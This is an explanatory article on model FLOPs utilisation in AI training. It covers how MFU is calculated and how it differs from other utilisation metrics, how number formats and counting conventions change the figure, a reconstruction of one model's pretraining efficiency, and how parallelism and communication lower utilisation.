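# Model FLOPs utilisation: what it measures, and why a low value is not always waste

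## What does model FLOPs utilisation measure?

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) measures how efficiently a group of computer chips trains an AI model. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. MFU is the rate at which a training run does the arithmetic its model requires, as a percentage of the highest rate the chips could theoretically reach. It matters mostly because the hardware is so expensive. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) put the value of recovering one percentage point across a large fleet of chips at millions of dollars.

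### One training step

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, or parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each training step starts with a batch of text, already split into short units called tokens. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers to predict every next token. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers from the errors in those predictions to calculate the direction in which each weight should change. For a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The step ends with an update to the weights. MFU counts the arithmetic in the two passes but not in the update.

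The chips that do this work are accelerators, such as NVIDIA and AMD GPUs or Google's TPUs. Each has a peak throughput, the FLOP/s it could reach if its matrix-multiplication units worked on every clock cycle. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 processor blocks, each of which can do 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. The clock for those operations runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second, so the chip's peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s. The peak is twice as high on 8-bit numbers, so a peak figure is meaningful only alongside its number format. A cluster is a set of accelerators on a fast shared network, and its peak is the sum of their peaks.

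*Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for Google's MaxText training software, also defines MFU as the time a step would take at peak throughput divided by its wall-clock time, which is the time that elapses between its start and its end. Suppose a step requires 495 trillion operations from each H100. At peak throughput, that would take half a second. If the step actually takes 1.25 seconds, the MFU is 40%.

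### Where the ratio comes from

Google researchers introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. According to NVIDIA (2026), most earlier reports had used hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU), which is the total number of operations the chips execute per second divided by their peak throughput. The problem with HFU is that it counts repeated operations.

Chips repeat some calculations because they are short of memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and for a big model these do not all fit on the chips. Engineers therefore have the chips discard most of them and compute them again later. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) found in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* that this added 30–40% to the time of their runs at NVIDIA. HFU counts the repeated calculations, but the model learns nothing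 more from the batch.

Their own results show how HFU can mislead. They timed a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 A100 GPUs, once with full recomputation and once with a selective method that recomputes only activations that take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute. The selective method raised MFU from 42.1% to 54.2%, and training ran 29% faster. Full recomputation adds roughly one forward pass, which is a third more arithmetic than the forward and backward passes alone, so the slow version's HFU is about 56%. The selective method adds less than 2% more arithmetic, so the fast version's HFU is about 55%, and an engineer choosing by HFU would have kept the slow version.

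MaxText's developers say they prefer MFU to HFU because, for a given model on given chips, MFU is inversely proportional to step time and HFU is not. HFU can never be lower than MFU for the same run. HFU is still useful for measuring how close the chips are to their limit on any workload, including ones other than training.

### Other figures that go by the name of utilisation

In *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, an analysis for the data-centre body Uptime Institute, Smolaks (2025) found that people use "utilization" to mean the share of time that servers are in operation, the percentage shown in monitoring tools, or MFU. For the first meaning, Smolaks cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that GPU servers do useful work 75–85% of the time. The operator of one cluster could therefore correctly report 80% by the first meaning, 100% by the second and 40% by the third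 in the same week.

*Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, by the infrastructure team at the research institute Ai2, defines occupancy as the fraction of available time that a cluster has assigned to some workload. An occupied chip can still do no work. At Ai2, researchers kept idle jobs running on the cluster so that they could connect to them when they needed a GPU for debugging.

The "GPU utilisation" percentage that monitoring tools display is the share of a sampling period, at most a second long, in which "one or more kernels was executing on the GPU" (NVIDIA, *NVML API Reference Guide*, 2025). A kernel here is a program of any size running on the chip. Baviskar (2025) shows in *GPU Utilization is a Misleading Metric* that utilisation is 100% when a kernel keeps only one of an H100's 132 processor blocks busy for ten seconds. It is also 100% when a program only moves data in and out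 of memory and calculates nothing.

For *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) ran training steps of small language models on single GPUs and logged both MFU and the percentage of time the GPU was busy. AMD's MI210 read 100% busy throughout, but its MFU averaged 1.2% when the step held one text sequence and 44.3% when it held 128. With 128 sequences, the chip did more than 35 times as much of the model's arithmetic per second, and its power draw roughly doubled, from 72 to 148 watts. AMD's counter is an extreme case, in effect an on/off flag. On the NVIDIA cards, the busy percentage started at 40–55% and levelled off near 90%, well before MFU did.

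Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU clusters, calls the busy percentage an "occupancy signal" in its documentation, whereas Ai2 uses "occupancy" to describe what the scheduler has allocated.

Goodput is the share of a run's wall-clock time spent on steps that survive into the final model. In long runs hardware fails, and the job then has to go back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and redo everything since. Google Cloud's *Monitor goodput with the ML Goodput Measurement library* also lists start-up, waiting for data and saving checkpoints as losses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's training went through 103 recoveries, with a median of 9.7 minutes before the first resumed step. Goodput was 73.2% until the team relaunched the job with its accumulated fixes, then 92.3% for the remaining fifth of the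 steps.

When engineers compute MFU from step duration, as MaxText's do, it excludes the hours lost between steps, so they have to multiply it by goodput to get utilisation over the whole run. At an assumed MFU of 40%, a run averages 29% of peak if its goodput is 73.2%, and 37% if its goodput is 92.3%. The higher goodput gives about a quarter more training per day at the same MFU.

Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, extend the multiplication for Google's TPUs. Their product combines terms for scheduling, time spent on progress that reaches a checkpoint, and program goodput, which is similar to MFU and equals a program's ideal execution time divided by its actual execution time. Their scheduling term is stricter than occupancy because a large job can run only when all its chips are ready at once. If 999 of 1,000 chips are up and waiting for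 the last one, occupancy is nearly full but the job can't run.

### Why a single accelerator falls short of its peak

Much of the loss in a big cluster comes from chips waiting for each other, but some occurs within each chip. In the Berlin experiments, each GPU ran alone, and even at 128 sequences per step the six GPUs averaged between 14.9% and 44.3% utilisation. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because Enskat and Wiesner switched off the faster attention routines that production software typically uses, to keep the comparison between vendors clean.

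One cause is that peak throughput describes only matrix multiplication. An H100 processor block can do 4,096 operations per cycle in its matrix units and 256 in its general-purpose units, and a transformer needs both. The other cause is the time spent fetching data from memory. Multiplying two large matrices takes many operations for each number the chip fetches, so fetching adds little time. Adding two long lists of numbers takes one operation for each pair fetched, so the arithmetic units spend most of the time waiting for data.

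Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, a study presented at a 2021 conference, measured what this does to BERT, a language model from Google. They took one layer of its larger version, ran it on NVIDIA's V100 GPUs with the standard PyTorch software, and sorted the operations into classes:

| Operations in a BERT layer | Share of FLOPs | Share of runtime |
|---|---|---|
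| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalisation (softmax, layer normalisation) | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Element-wise work (additions, activation functions, dropout) | 0.03% | 13.5% |

So 0.2% of the FLOPs took 39% of the time. This limits MFU even when nothing has gone wrong. If the matrix multiplications had run at peak speed for the other 61%, the layer's MFU would have been about 61%. The actual MFU is lower because they run below peak.

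Better software recovers part of this. Ivanov and colleagues fused neighbouring small operations into single kernels, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back, and they rearranged the data's layout in memory. Compared with general-purpose software, this sped up training of the layer 1.30 times and of the whole of BERT 1.19 times, a decent gain but far too small to close the gap.

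The mechanism behind the BERT figures also applies to current models, and NVIDIA was still citing the figures in December 2026, but the 39% is probably too high for a large model. Matrix work in the layers grows with the square of their width, while most of the small operations grow only in proportion to it, so wider models spend a larger share of their time on matrix work, which the chip does best. NVIDIA's recomputation experiments are consistent with this. With the selective method, MFU was 41.5% for a model of 22 billion parameters and 56.3% for one of a trillion, even though the larger model ran on 512 GPUs and the smaller on eight.

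The hardware also limits utilisation, whatever the model's design. Pedersen and colleagues ran only large matrix multiplications on an H100 and sampled its clock a thousand times a second. The clock averaged 1,352 MHz, while the peak figure assumes 1,830 MHz. The chip's power and heat controls slow it down under sustained load. At the lower clock, even a program made up purely of matrix multiplication could reach only about 74% of peak. Padding lowers this a little further, because the matrix units work on tiles of fixed size and fill the edges with zeros, though for large, well-aligned matrices this added only 2–3% extra operations on average.

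### Is a 20% run wasting 80% of its hardware?

The gap between a run's MFU and 100% overstates the waste, because 100% is not achievable in practice. According to MaxText's documentation, which notes this limit, an MFU of 25% means that four times the performance is possible, and most people interpret the figure this way at first. If a single chip on an ideal task reaches only about 74%, at least a quarter of the gap could never have been recovered. A fairer benchmark is the MFU that well-tuned training runs reach, which Baviskar puts at around 35–45%.

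By that standard, a 20% run may well be wasteful. A customer of Baviskar's company, Trainy, which manages GPU clusters, was training a language model with 100% GPU utilisation but an MFU of about 20%. MFU rose to 38% after engineers switched to fused kernels and improved how the model was split across the chips. Trainy credits these changes with a fourfold speed-up, but the rise in MFU would explain only about a twofold speed-up if the model and hardware stayed the same. Pedersen and colleagues also treated an average of about 20% across NVIDIA's internal training jobs as a shortfall, because they considered 35–50% healthy.

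A team can also end up at 20% by using more chips to finish sooner. Training time is the total arithmetic divided by the product of MFU, the number of chips and the peak FLOP/s of each chip. Suppose 1,000 accelerators at an MFU of 40% would finish a model in two months, and using 4,000 would lower the MFU to 20% because of the extra communication. The larger cluster would deliver twice as many useful FLOP/s and finish in one month. It would also use twice as many device-hours (the number of accelerators times the hours the team holds them), so the model would cost about twice as much to train. A team that badly wants the model a month earlier might knowingly accept that cost, and its MFU would be the same 20% as that of Trainy's customer.

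## How is it calculated, and how reliable are the figures?

MFU is the tokens a cluster processes per second, multiplied by the FLOPs the model requires per token and divided by the cluster's peak FLOPs per second.

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOPs per token}}{\text{number of accelerators} \times \text{peak FLOP/s of each}}$$

Engineers measure how many tokens the model processes per second and look up the hardware's peak FLOPs per second in a specification sheet. They have to work out the FLOPs per token from the model's design, and most mistakes happen in this step. Teams also differ in which operations they count, so the same model running at the same speed can have an MFU of 77% or 86%. In one job at NVIDIA, the training software reported a figure almost three times too high.

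### FLOPs per token

Nearly all of a transformer's arithmetic is multiplication by weight matrices, so the count starts from the number of parameters, N. In the forward pass, each token uses each weight once, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOPs. The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size for each matrix, one to compute the gradient for the weights and the other to compute the gradient for the matrix's inputs, which the previous layer needs. That adds four FLOPs per weight, so training takes about 6N FLOPs per token. OpenAI researchers used this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and it is still the usual starting point.

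Attention, the part of a transformer in which each token draws on other tokens in the text, needs a second term, because some of its multiplications involve no weights. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Within a head, the chip compares a list of Q numbers for the current token with a similar list for each of the T tokens in the sequence. It then uses the resulting scores to add up T more lists of the same length. Each of these two operations takes 2QT FLOPs in the forward pass and twice that in the backward pass, so together they take 12QT. With H heads in each of L layers, the full formula is:

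$$\text{FLOPs per token} = 6N + 12 \cdot L \cdot H \cdot Q \cdot T$$

Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues (2023) calculated MFU for Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama language model in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*. Meta had reported a speed of about 380 tokens per second per A100 GPU, with sequences of 2,048 tokens. The parameters account for 390 billion FLOPs per token and attention for another 16 billion. At 380 tokens per second, that is 154 trillion FLOP/s. The A100's peak is 312 trillion, so the MFU was 49%.

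Attention made up only 4% of the total there, but its share grows with sequence length. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, gives the ratio of the attention term to the parameter term as T/(8D) for a typical design, where T is the sequence length and D is the model's width. With a width of about 8,000, the two terms are equal at around 64,000 tokens.

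For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, N counts only the active parameters, which are the ones the chips use to process a given token. Each layer of such a model holds many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Beam, the open-weight model that the company Reflection introduced in November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer for each token, which leaves 23.4 billion active. Using the total instead would have raised Beam's calculated steady MFU from 21% to 450%.

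That error would be obvious, but a formula that doesn't match the model might cause less obvious ones. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.flops_formulas*, part of its reinforcement-learning software, has a separate function for each family of models, and the function for Mixtral, an MoE family, counts only the experts that the router selects. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, also specifies active parameters, but its tool uses the total if the active count is missing. For an MoE model with a modest number of experts, the resulting utilisation figure might be too high and still look believable.

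### Reconstructing Beam's pretraining run

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives enough detail to check its MFU against the length of the run. Reflection counted 6 FLOPs per active parameter. It included the output projection, the final matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. It left out the input embedding, since the model only looks up each incoming token in a table, which needs no multiplication. It also left out the attention term, which it put at about 2% of the total. The run used 6,144 GB300 GPUs, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, and processed 23.8 trillion tokens. The calculation below is a reconstruction from those inputs, not Reflection's own.

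| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per token | 6 × 23.4 billion | 140 billion |
| Cluster peak | 6,144 × 2,250 trillion FLOP/s | 13.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Speed at 21% MFU | 21% of the peak ÷ 140 billion | 20.7 million tokens/s |
| Total work | 23.8 trillion tokens × 140 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| Computing time at 21% MFU | total work ÷ 21% of the peak | 13.3 days |
| Computing time at 18% MFU | total work ÷ 18% of the peak | 15.5 days |

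Reflection gives 21% as the steady-state MFU and 18% as the average over all the steps it ran. Pretraining took 21.9 days, but the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of them, leaving 20.2. Goodput was 77%, and 77% of 20.2 days is about 15.5 days, which matches the computing time implied by the 18% average. The agreement is reassuring because MFU is calculated from step times and a formula, while goodput comes from a record of interruptions. However, the report's goodput table lists the 77% next to the full 21.9 days. If it applied to that whole period, the cluster would have computed for 16.9 days and the average MFU would have been nearer 17% than 18%, so 20.2 days fits better.

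The difference between 21% and 18% comes from restarts. After each of the run's 103 recoveries, the GPUs took time to get back to full speed, which Reflection calls the "MFU climb". The median time to reach 90% of the usual MFU was 34 minutes, and the median to reach 95% was 50 minutes. Including the wait before the first resumed step, a typical restart took about an hour, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before the climb was over. Goodput doesn't count this loss, because the slow steps still contribute to the final model, but the loss does lower the average MFU.

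The climbs seem to explain most, though perhaps not all, of the gap. At a constant 21%, the run would have needed 2.2 fewer days of computing. If MFU rose in a straight line from zero to 90% over 34 minutes and then levelled off, each restart would lose the equivalent of about 20 minutes at full speed, and 103 restarts would lose about a day and a half. The rest might come from a few climbs that took much longer than the median, or from rounding in the 21% and the 18%.

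The right figure depends on the comparison. Hagemann and colleagues timed ten steps for each configuration and dropped the first because warm-up slowed it. A benchmark like that is best compared with Beam's 21%. For the cost of the whole run, the relevant figure is about 14% of peak, the average over the 20.2 days (18% MFU × 77% goodput).

### One speed, several percentages

One thing teams count differently is the attention term. A language model predicts the next token from earlier ones, so each token attends, on average, to only half the sequence. The appendix to *CWM* (2025), a paper on a coding model from Meta, therefore halves the term's coefficient from 12 to 6, the causal count. The formula in the OpenAI paper also works out at 6, but Hagemann and colleagues use the full 12, as do Enskat and Wiesner. NVIDIA's code counts full attention for Mixtral but uses the causal count for Alibaba's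 Qwen2 models, so figures for the two families are not directly comparable.

Counting attention would change Beam's figure a lot. Its pretraining sequences were 16,384 tokens long, and it has 52 layers with 48 heads of size 128. The standard attention term therefore adds 63 billion FLOPs per token to the 140 billion for the parameters, which raises the MFU from 21% to 30%. The causal count gives 26%. Both figures are too high, because five out of every six of Beam's attention layers attend only to the previous 512 tokens, and no token can attend to anything outside its own document. Leaving attention out, as Reflection did, is therefore the better approximation here. It is probably less accurate for Beam's later long-context training, where the reported MFU was lower still.

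Vocabulary size has a smaller effect. The input embedding is a lookup table, so its parameters aren't used in any multiplication, but only some teams subtract them from N. Hagemann and colleagues gave their models a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and acknowledge that this can make their MFU look better than that of models with smaller vocabularies. With a hidden size of 5,120, the input embedding for that vocabulary would hold about 655 million parameters, around 5% of a 13-billion-parameter model.

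Older publications often count recomputation too. The published formula for training time with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, uses 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, which is what one would expect if the chips ran the forward pass a second time. By that count, an 18-billion-parameter model on 256 A100s reached 135 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 43% of peak. Hagemann and colleagues converted this figure to MFU to compare it with their own runs, and got 34%.

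The time used in the calculation can also vary. For Google's TPUs, the CCL-Bench tool divides the model's FLOPs by the time during which operations that perform FLOPs were running. This excludes time when a chip is only waiting for data, so the result is higher than an MFU based on the whole step.

### Number formats and the choice of peak

The number format usually makes the biggest difference to the MFU figure. On NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GB200, the peak for 4-bit numbers (FP4) is four times the peak for BF16, a common 16-bit training format. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3-style model at 37,200 tokens per second per GPU with most of the matrix work in FP4, compared with 18,800 in BF16. Hu reports the faster run as 86.3% MFU relative to the BF16 peak, and notes that this is not the share of the chip's FP4 capacity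 in use. A fast enough FP4 run could exceed 100% on this measure.

Full attention, no input embeddings and the GB200's BF16 peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s reproduce Hu's figure. Other conventions give these values for the same 37,200 tokens per second:

| Peak in the denominator | Full attention | Causal attention |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 86% | 77% |
| FP4 | 22% | 19% |

The MFU in the FP4 row is slightly too low, because some of the work, such as the output projection, stayed in BF16, which has a lower peak. Measured against the peak of each run's own format, MFU was about 44% for the BF16 run and about 22% for the FP4 run, even though switching to FP4 nearly doubled the training speed. The FP4 run also learned slightly less from the same data, with a final training loss 2.1% higher than the BF16 run's, which no version of MFU would reflect.

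Pedersen and colleagues saw the reverse in a 30-day pretraining run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs at NVIDIA. The model was an MoE that combined attention with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention, and the run mixed BF16, an 8-bit format and NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of FP4. Since no single peak applies to a mixture, they calculated an effective peak:

$$P_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_i F_i}{\sum_i F_i / P_i}$$

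Here F is the number of FLOPs the chips do in each format and P is that format's peak, so the denominator is the shortest time in which the chips could do all the work. While debugging, the engineers switched the run to BF16 alone several times. The GPUs did roughly as many FLOPs per second as before, but the peak was lower, so the MFU rose.

Suppose a GPU performs 800 trillion FLOP/s, with half the operations in BF16, which has a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, and half in NVFP4, which has a peak of 10,000 trillion. The effective peak for this mix is 4,000 trillion FLOP/s, so the MFU is 20%. If the GPU ran at the same speed entirely in BF16, the MFU would be 32%, but the model would train no faster. Equal speeds would also suggest that something other than arithmetic limits the mixed-format run, since NVFP4 should otherwise make it faster.

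Even within one format, the calculated peak depends on the clock speed assumed. The H100's matrix units run at up to 1,830 MHz, but other parts of the chip can reach 1,980 MHz. Using the higher clock by mistake would give a BF16 peak of 1,070 trillion FLOP/s instead of 989 trillion, and a run at 40% MFU would appear to be at 37%.

Which chips to count is also a choice. Reflection ran Beam's pretraining on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the others as spares, which did lower-priority work in the meantime. Its total of 6,144 GPUs includes only those that trained the model. Counting the spares would lower the utilisation from 21% to just under 19%. Leaving them out seems fair for a measure of the training run, but the cluster's owner has to pay for all 72 GPUs in each rack.

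### Reading utilisation from the chip

When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed efficiency on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters, only about 20% of the workloads reported an MFU at all. Every training framework needs extra code to calculate it, and someone has to update that code for each new type of model. They therefore proposed a measure that needs no formula for the model. They called it Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), and in a December 2026 post NVIDIA renamed it Tensor Flop Utilization. It uses two readings that the GPUs already provide:

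$$\text{OFU} = \text{share of cycles with the matrix units active} \times \frac{\text{current clock speed}}{\text{maximum clock speed}}$$

If an H100's matrix units are active in 40% of cycles while the chip runs at 1,500 MHz instead of 1,830, OFU is 40% × 1,500/1,830, or 33%. The clock ratio accounts for the chip running fewer cycles per second than the peak figure assumes. The number format doesn't affect the calculation, because the matrix units are either active or idle in a given cycle, whatever the format.

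Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on work with a known number of FLOPs. For each of seven combinations of GPU and number format, they ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, each for five minutes. OFU was usually one or two percentage points too high, because the counter includes the padding. After they corrected for this, the error was at most two points in 95–100% of the multiplications, depending on the combination. Clock readings could also add error, because each is a snapshot and the clock can change several times a second. With readings every 30 seconds over 50 minutes, this added an uncertainty of at most 0.22 points. The counters are therefore accurate for matrix multiplication, but these tests don't show how well they track MFU in real training.

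One comparison of OFU with the MFU reported by Megatron-LM covered 608 training jobs that an internal research group ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% for OFU and 25.1% for MFU, but this was partly because errors in both directions cancelled out. The typical gap for a single job was 6.2 points, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.53, where 1 would be perfect. The measures agreed more closely on large jobs. The average gap was below 5 points in every size group from 768 GPUs upwards, compared with 12 points for jobs on 16 GPUs.

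### The miscounted jobs

Pedersen and colleagues looked into the biggest discrepancies and found two mistakes in how Megatron-LM counted FLOPs. The worse one affected a 288-GPU job training a 16-billion-parameter MoE model. Its reported MFU was 54.27%, which made it look like one of the most efficient jobs at the company, but the figure from the counters was 25.58%. The model compresses each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts, so the experts need much less computation. Megatron-LM's formula assumed that they worked on all 2,048 numbers, which overstated the model's FLOPs about threefold. With the correct count, the MFU was 18.45%.

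The other mistake affected MoE models that combined attention with Mamba layers, because Megatron-LM counted every layer as attention plus an ordinary dense block. For one such job, the reported MFU was 24.51%, while OFU was 15.56%. After the developers corrected the formula, runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs had a reported MFU of 17.8–18.0% and an OFU of 18.5–18.7%.

Excluding the 82 jobs that these mistakes affected raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.78. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large gaps consistently came from wrong formulas, not from the counters. Their evidence is good for the cases they investigated, since they could identify the faulty reasoning and the gap shrank when they fixed it. But in about one in six of the remaining jobs, the two measures still differed by more than 10 points. The counters agreed much better with MFU in the 6,144-GPU pretraining run, where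 the formula suited the architecture and mix of formats. The two measures differed by less than one point on average in that run, and their correlation across its 174 separate jobs was 0.98.

Recomputation probably explains some of the remaining gaps. OFU includes every matrix multiplication the chip performs, so it is an estimate of HFU and can match MFU closely only when the chips repeat little work. In the 288-GPU job, the OFU from the counters was 25.58% even after the correction, about 7 points above the MFU of 18.45%. Counting a full second forward pass would add a third to the model's arithmetic and raise the 18.45% to 24.6%, which is close to the OFU, though other causes are possible.

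In another case, recomputation definitely caused the gap between MFU and OFU. An 8-billion-parameter video-generation model, trained on 256 GB200s, had a reported MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. The chips repeated the whole forward pass in every step, so they did about four units of arithmetic for every three the model required. Pedersen and colleagues added the repeated pass to the formula, which raised the MFU to 33%, and they treat this as correcting an error. But the 26% was correct by Google's original definition, and NVIDIA's December post also subtracts recomputation when it defines MFU. The 33% is the run's HFU. The counters also include recomputation, so, like HFU, they can favour the slower of two versions of a training program.

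## How do communication and parallelisation lower it?

A cluster falls short of its peak because its accelerators compute slowly or because they stop computing and wait. Dash and Wang (2026), in *Piper*, a paper on a training system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, separate the two losses by writing MFU as a product:

$$\text{MFU} = \text{hardware efficiency} \times (1 - b - C)$$

MFU is hardware efficiency multiplied by the compute fraction. Hardware efficiency is the share of peak throughput that the accelerators reach while they are computing. The compute fraction is the share of the step they spend computing, which is what remains after pipeline gaps and communication. If hardware efficiency is 55%, pipeline gaps take 15% of the step and communication takes 25%, the compute fraction is 60% and the MFU is 55% × 60%, or 33%.

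When one chip trains a model, it has no idle time and nothing to send, so its MFU equals its hardware efficiency. Spreading the model over more chips lowers the compute fraction. It can also lower hardware efficiency, because each chip multiplies smaller matrices. A chip can compute and communicate at the same time, so C in the formula should include only the communication that delays computation.

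### Why engineers split models

Some splitting is unavoidable, because large models do not fit in one chip's memory. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online book about training on GPU clusters, counts 16 bytes per parameter in the usual mix of number formats: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser (the software that updates the weights) keeps. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 GB, the memory of 14 H100s. Activations need additional memory. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the total for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama at about 12,900 GB with sequences of 8,000 tokens, which would fill about 160 H100s.

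How much splitting the work lowers utilisation depends on the links between the chips. The GB300 racks that trained Beam connect their GPUs with NVLink, NVIDIA's fast short-range connection, which carries 900 GB per second out of each GPU. The network between racks carries 50 GB (400 gigabits) per second per GPU, an eighteenth as much. H100 servers have a similar gap, but only eight GPUs share the fast links.

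### Data parallelism and sharded weights

In data parallelism, each accelerator holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The accelerators exchange nothing until the backward pass has produced gradients, which they then add together so that every copy gets the same update. This operation is called an all-reduce, and it usually has two stages. In the first, a reduce-scatter, each accelerator adds up all the copies' values for one slice of the gradients. In the second, an all-gather, the accelerators share the finished slices until each has all of them.

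According to *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (Amer, Karim and colleagues, 2026), each chip in an all-reduce moves nearly twice the size of the gradients. A model with 8 billion parameters has 16 GB of 16-bit gradients, so each chip sends about 32 GB, which takes 0.64 seconds at 50 GB per second. This volume depends on the size of the model, not on how much text the chip has processed, so a larger per-device batch makes the exchange a smaller part of the step.

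Plain data parallelism uses a lot of memory because every chip stores the same weights, gradients and optimiser state. Engineers can shard them so that each chip stores only a slice. A family of methods called ZeRO does this in stages. ZeRO-1 shards the optimiser state, ZeRO-2 also shards the gradients, and ZeRO-3 also shards the weights. PyTorch's fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) shards all three, like ZeRO-3.

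*Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (Anthony, Michalowicz and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for how much data each ZeRO variant sends. The formulas agreed well with logged messages from training runs on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, for models from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 send no more than plain data parallelism. ZeRO-3 sends 50% more, about three times the size of the model per step, because a chip has to collect a layer's weights from the others before it can use them. With ZeRO-3, a chip may also have to wait for weights at every layer, whereas with plain data parallelism it waits only for gradients.

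### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across a group of chips. Every chip multiplies the same tokens by its own slice of the matrix, and the group adds the partial results with an all-reduce. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block, and two more in the backward pass.

The chips usually can't do much while they wait, because the next operation needs the completed sum, so tensor parallelism only works well over fast links. According to *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler*, a post by SkyPilot, which sells scheduling software, Hugging Face measured a 43% drop in training throughput when it moved this traffic from NVLink to InfiniBand, a common network between servers. Tensor parallelism can also reduce hardware efficiency, since each chip multiplies narrower matrices.

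### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage processes some text and sends the activations to the next stage, and gradients travel the other way in the backward pass. These messages are small because they contain only the activations or gradients at the boundary between two stages. Pipeline parallelism lowers utilisation mainly through idle time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first text reaches it, and the first stage runs out of forward work while the later ones are still busy.

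To shorten the wait, engineers divide the batch into microbatches and feed them through one after another. Suppose there are p stages and m microbatches, and each microbatch spends one unit of time in each stage. The last stage finishes the forward pass after m + p − 1 units. Every stage has worked for m of them and been idle for the other p − 1. The backward pass repeats the pattern in reverse, so the idle share of the step, or pipeline bubble, is:

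$$b = \frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

With 8 pipeline stages and 32 microbatches, each stage is idle for 7/39 of the time, or 18%. With 128 microbatches the idle share falls to 5%, and with 8 it rises to 47%. A team can't add microbatches indefinitely, because each has to contain at least one sequence.

The order of the forward and backward passes also affects how much memory each stage needs. GPipe, an early schedule, runs all the forward passes before any backward pass, so each stage has to store activations for every microbatch. The 1F1B schedule ("one forward, one backward") alternates between the two once the pipeline is full, so it can discard a microbatch's activations sooner, but its memory use is uneven across stages. In Dash and Wang's memory model, the first of eight stages stores activations for eight microbatches at its peak and the last stage for only one, so the first stage determines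 whether the model fits.

Other schedules shrink the bubble directly. Interleaving does this by giving each group of chips several short runs of layers instead of one long one. This adds messages, however, and NVIDIA finds that a moderate amount of interleaving is often best. The Zero Bubble schedule, which Amer and colleagues also review, separates the two multiplications of the backward pass. Chips compute the gradient for a layer's inputs immediately, because the previous stage needs it, and compute the gradient for the weights later, when they would otherwise be idle.

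All of these schedules also depend on stages taking equally long. DeepSeek-V3, a large MoE model, has three ordinary layers, 58 MoE layers and some extra components. NVIDIA's engineers put the three ordinary layers in one stretch of the pipeline because together they take about as long as two MoE layers.

### Expert parallelism

In an MoE model, engineers can place different experts on different chips without splitting any expert's matrices. The chips must then send each token to its experts and back using an all-to-all, an exchange in which every chip sends different data to every other chip. Each MoE layer needs two all-to-alls in the forward pass, one to send the tokens and one to return the results, and two more in the backward pass.

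Dividing a message's size by the bandwidth gives a fair estimate of how long an exchange takes. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token with 7,168 numbers and sends it to 8 experts. If a GPU holds one sequence of 4,096 tokens in a 16-bit format, it has 470 MB to dispatch. With the experts spread over 64 GPUs, all but a 64th of that goes to other GPUs. Sending it would take about 0.5 milliseconds over the links in a GB200 rack, at 900 GB per second, and about 9 milliseconds at 50 GB per second.

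NVIDIA timed the exchange for a layer with these dimensions. It used the standard software and HybridEP, its own faster program, which avoids sending duplicate copies of a token. The times below are in milliseconds for one dispatch:

| GPUs sharing the experts | GB200, standard | GB200, HybridEP | H100, standard | H100, HybridEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 1.27 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 5.77 | 1.49 |
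| 32 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 8.06 | 3.06 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 9.16 | 4.63 |

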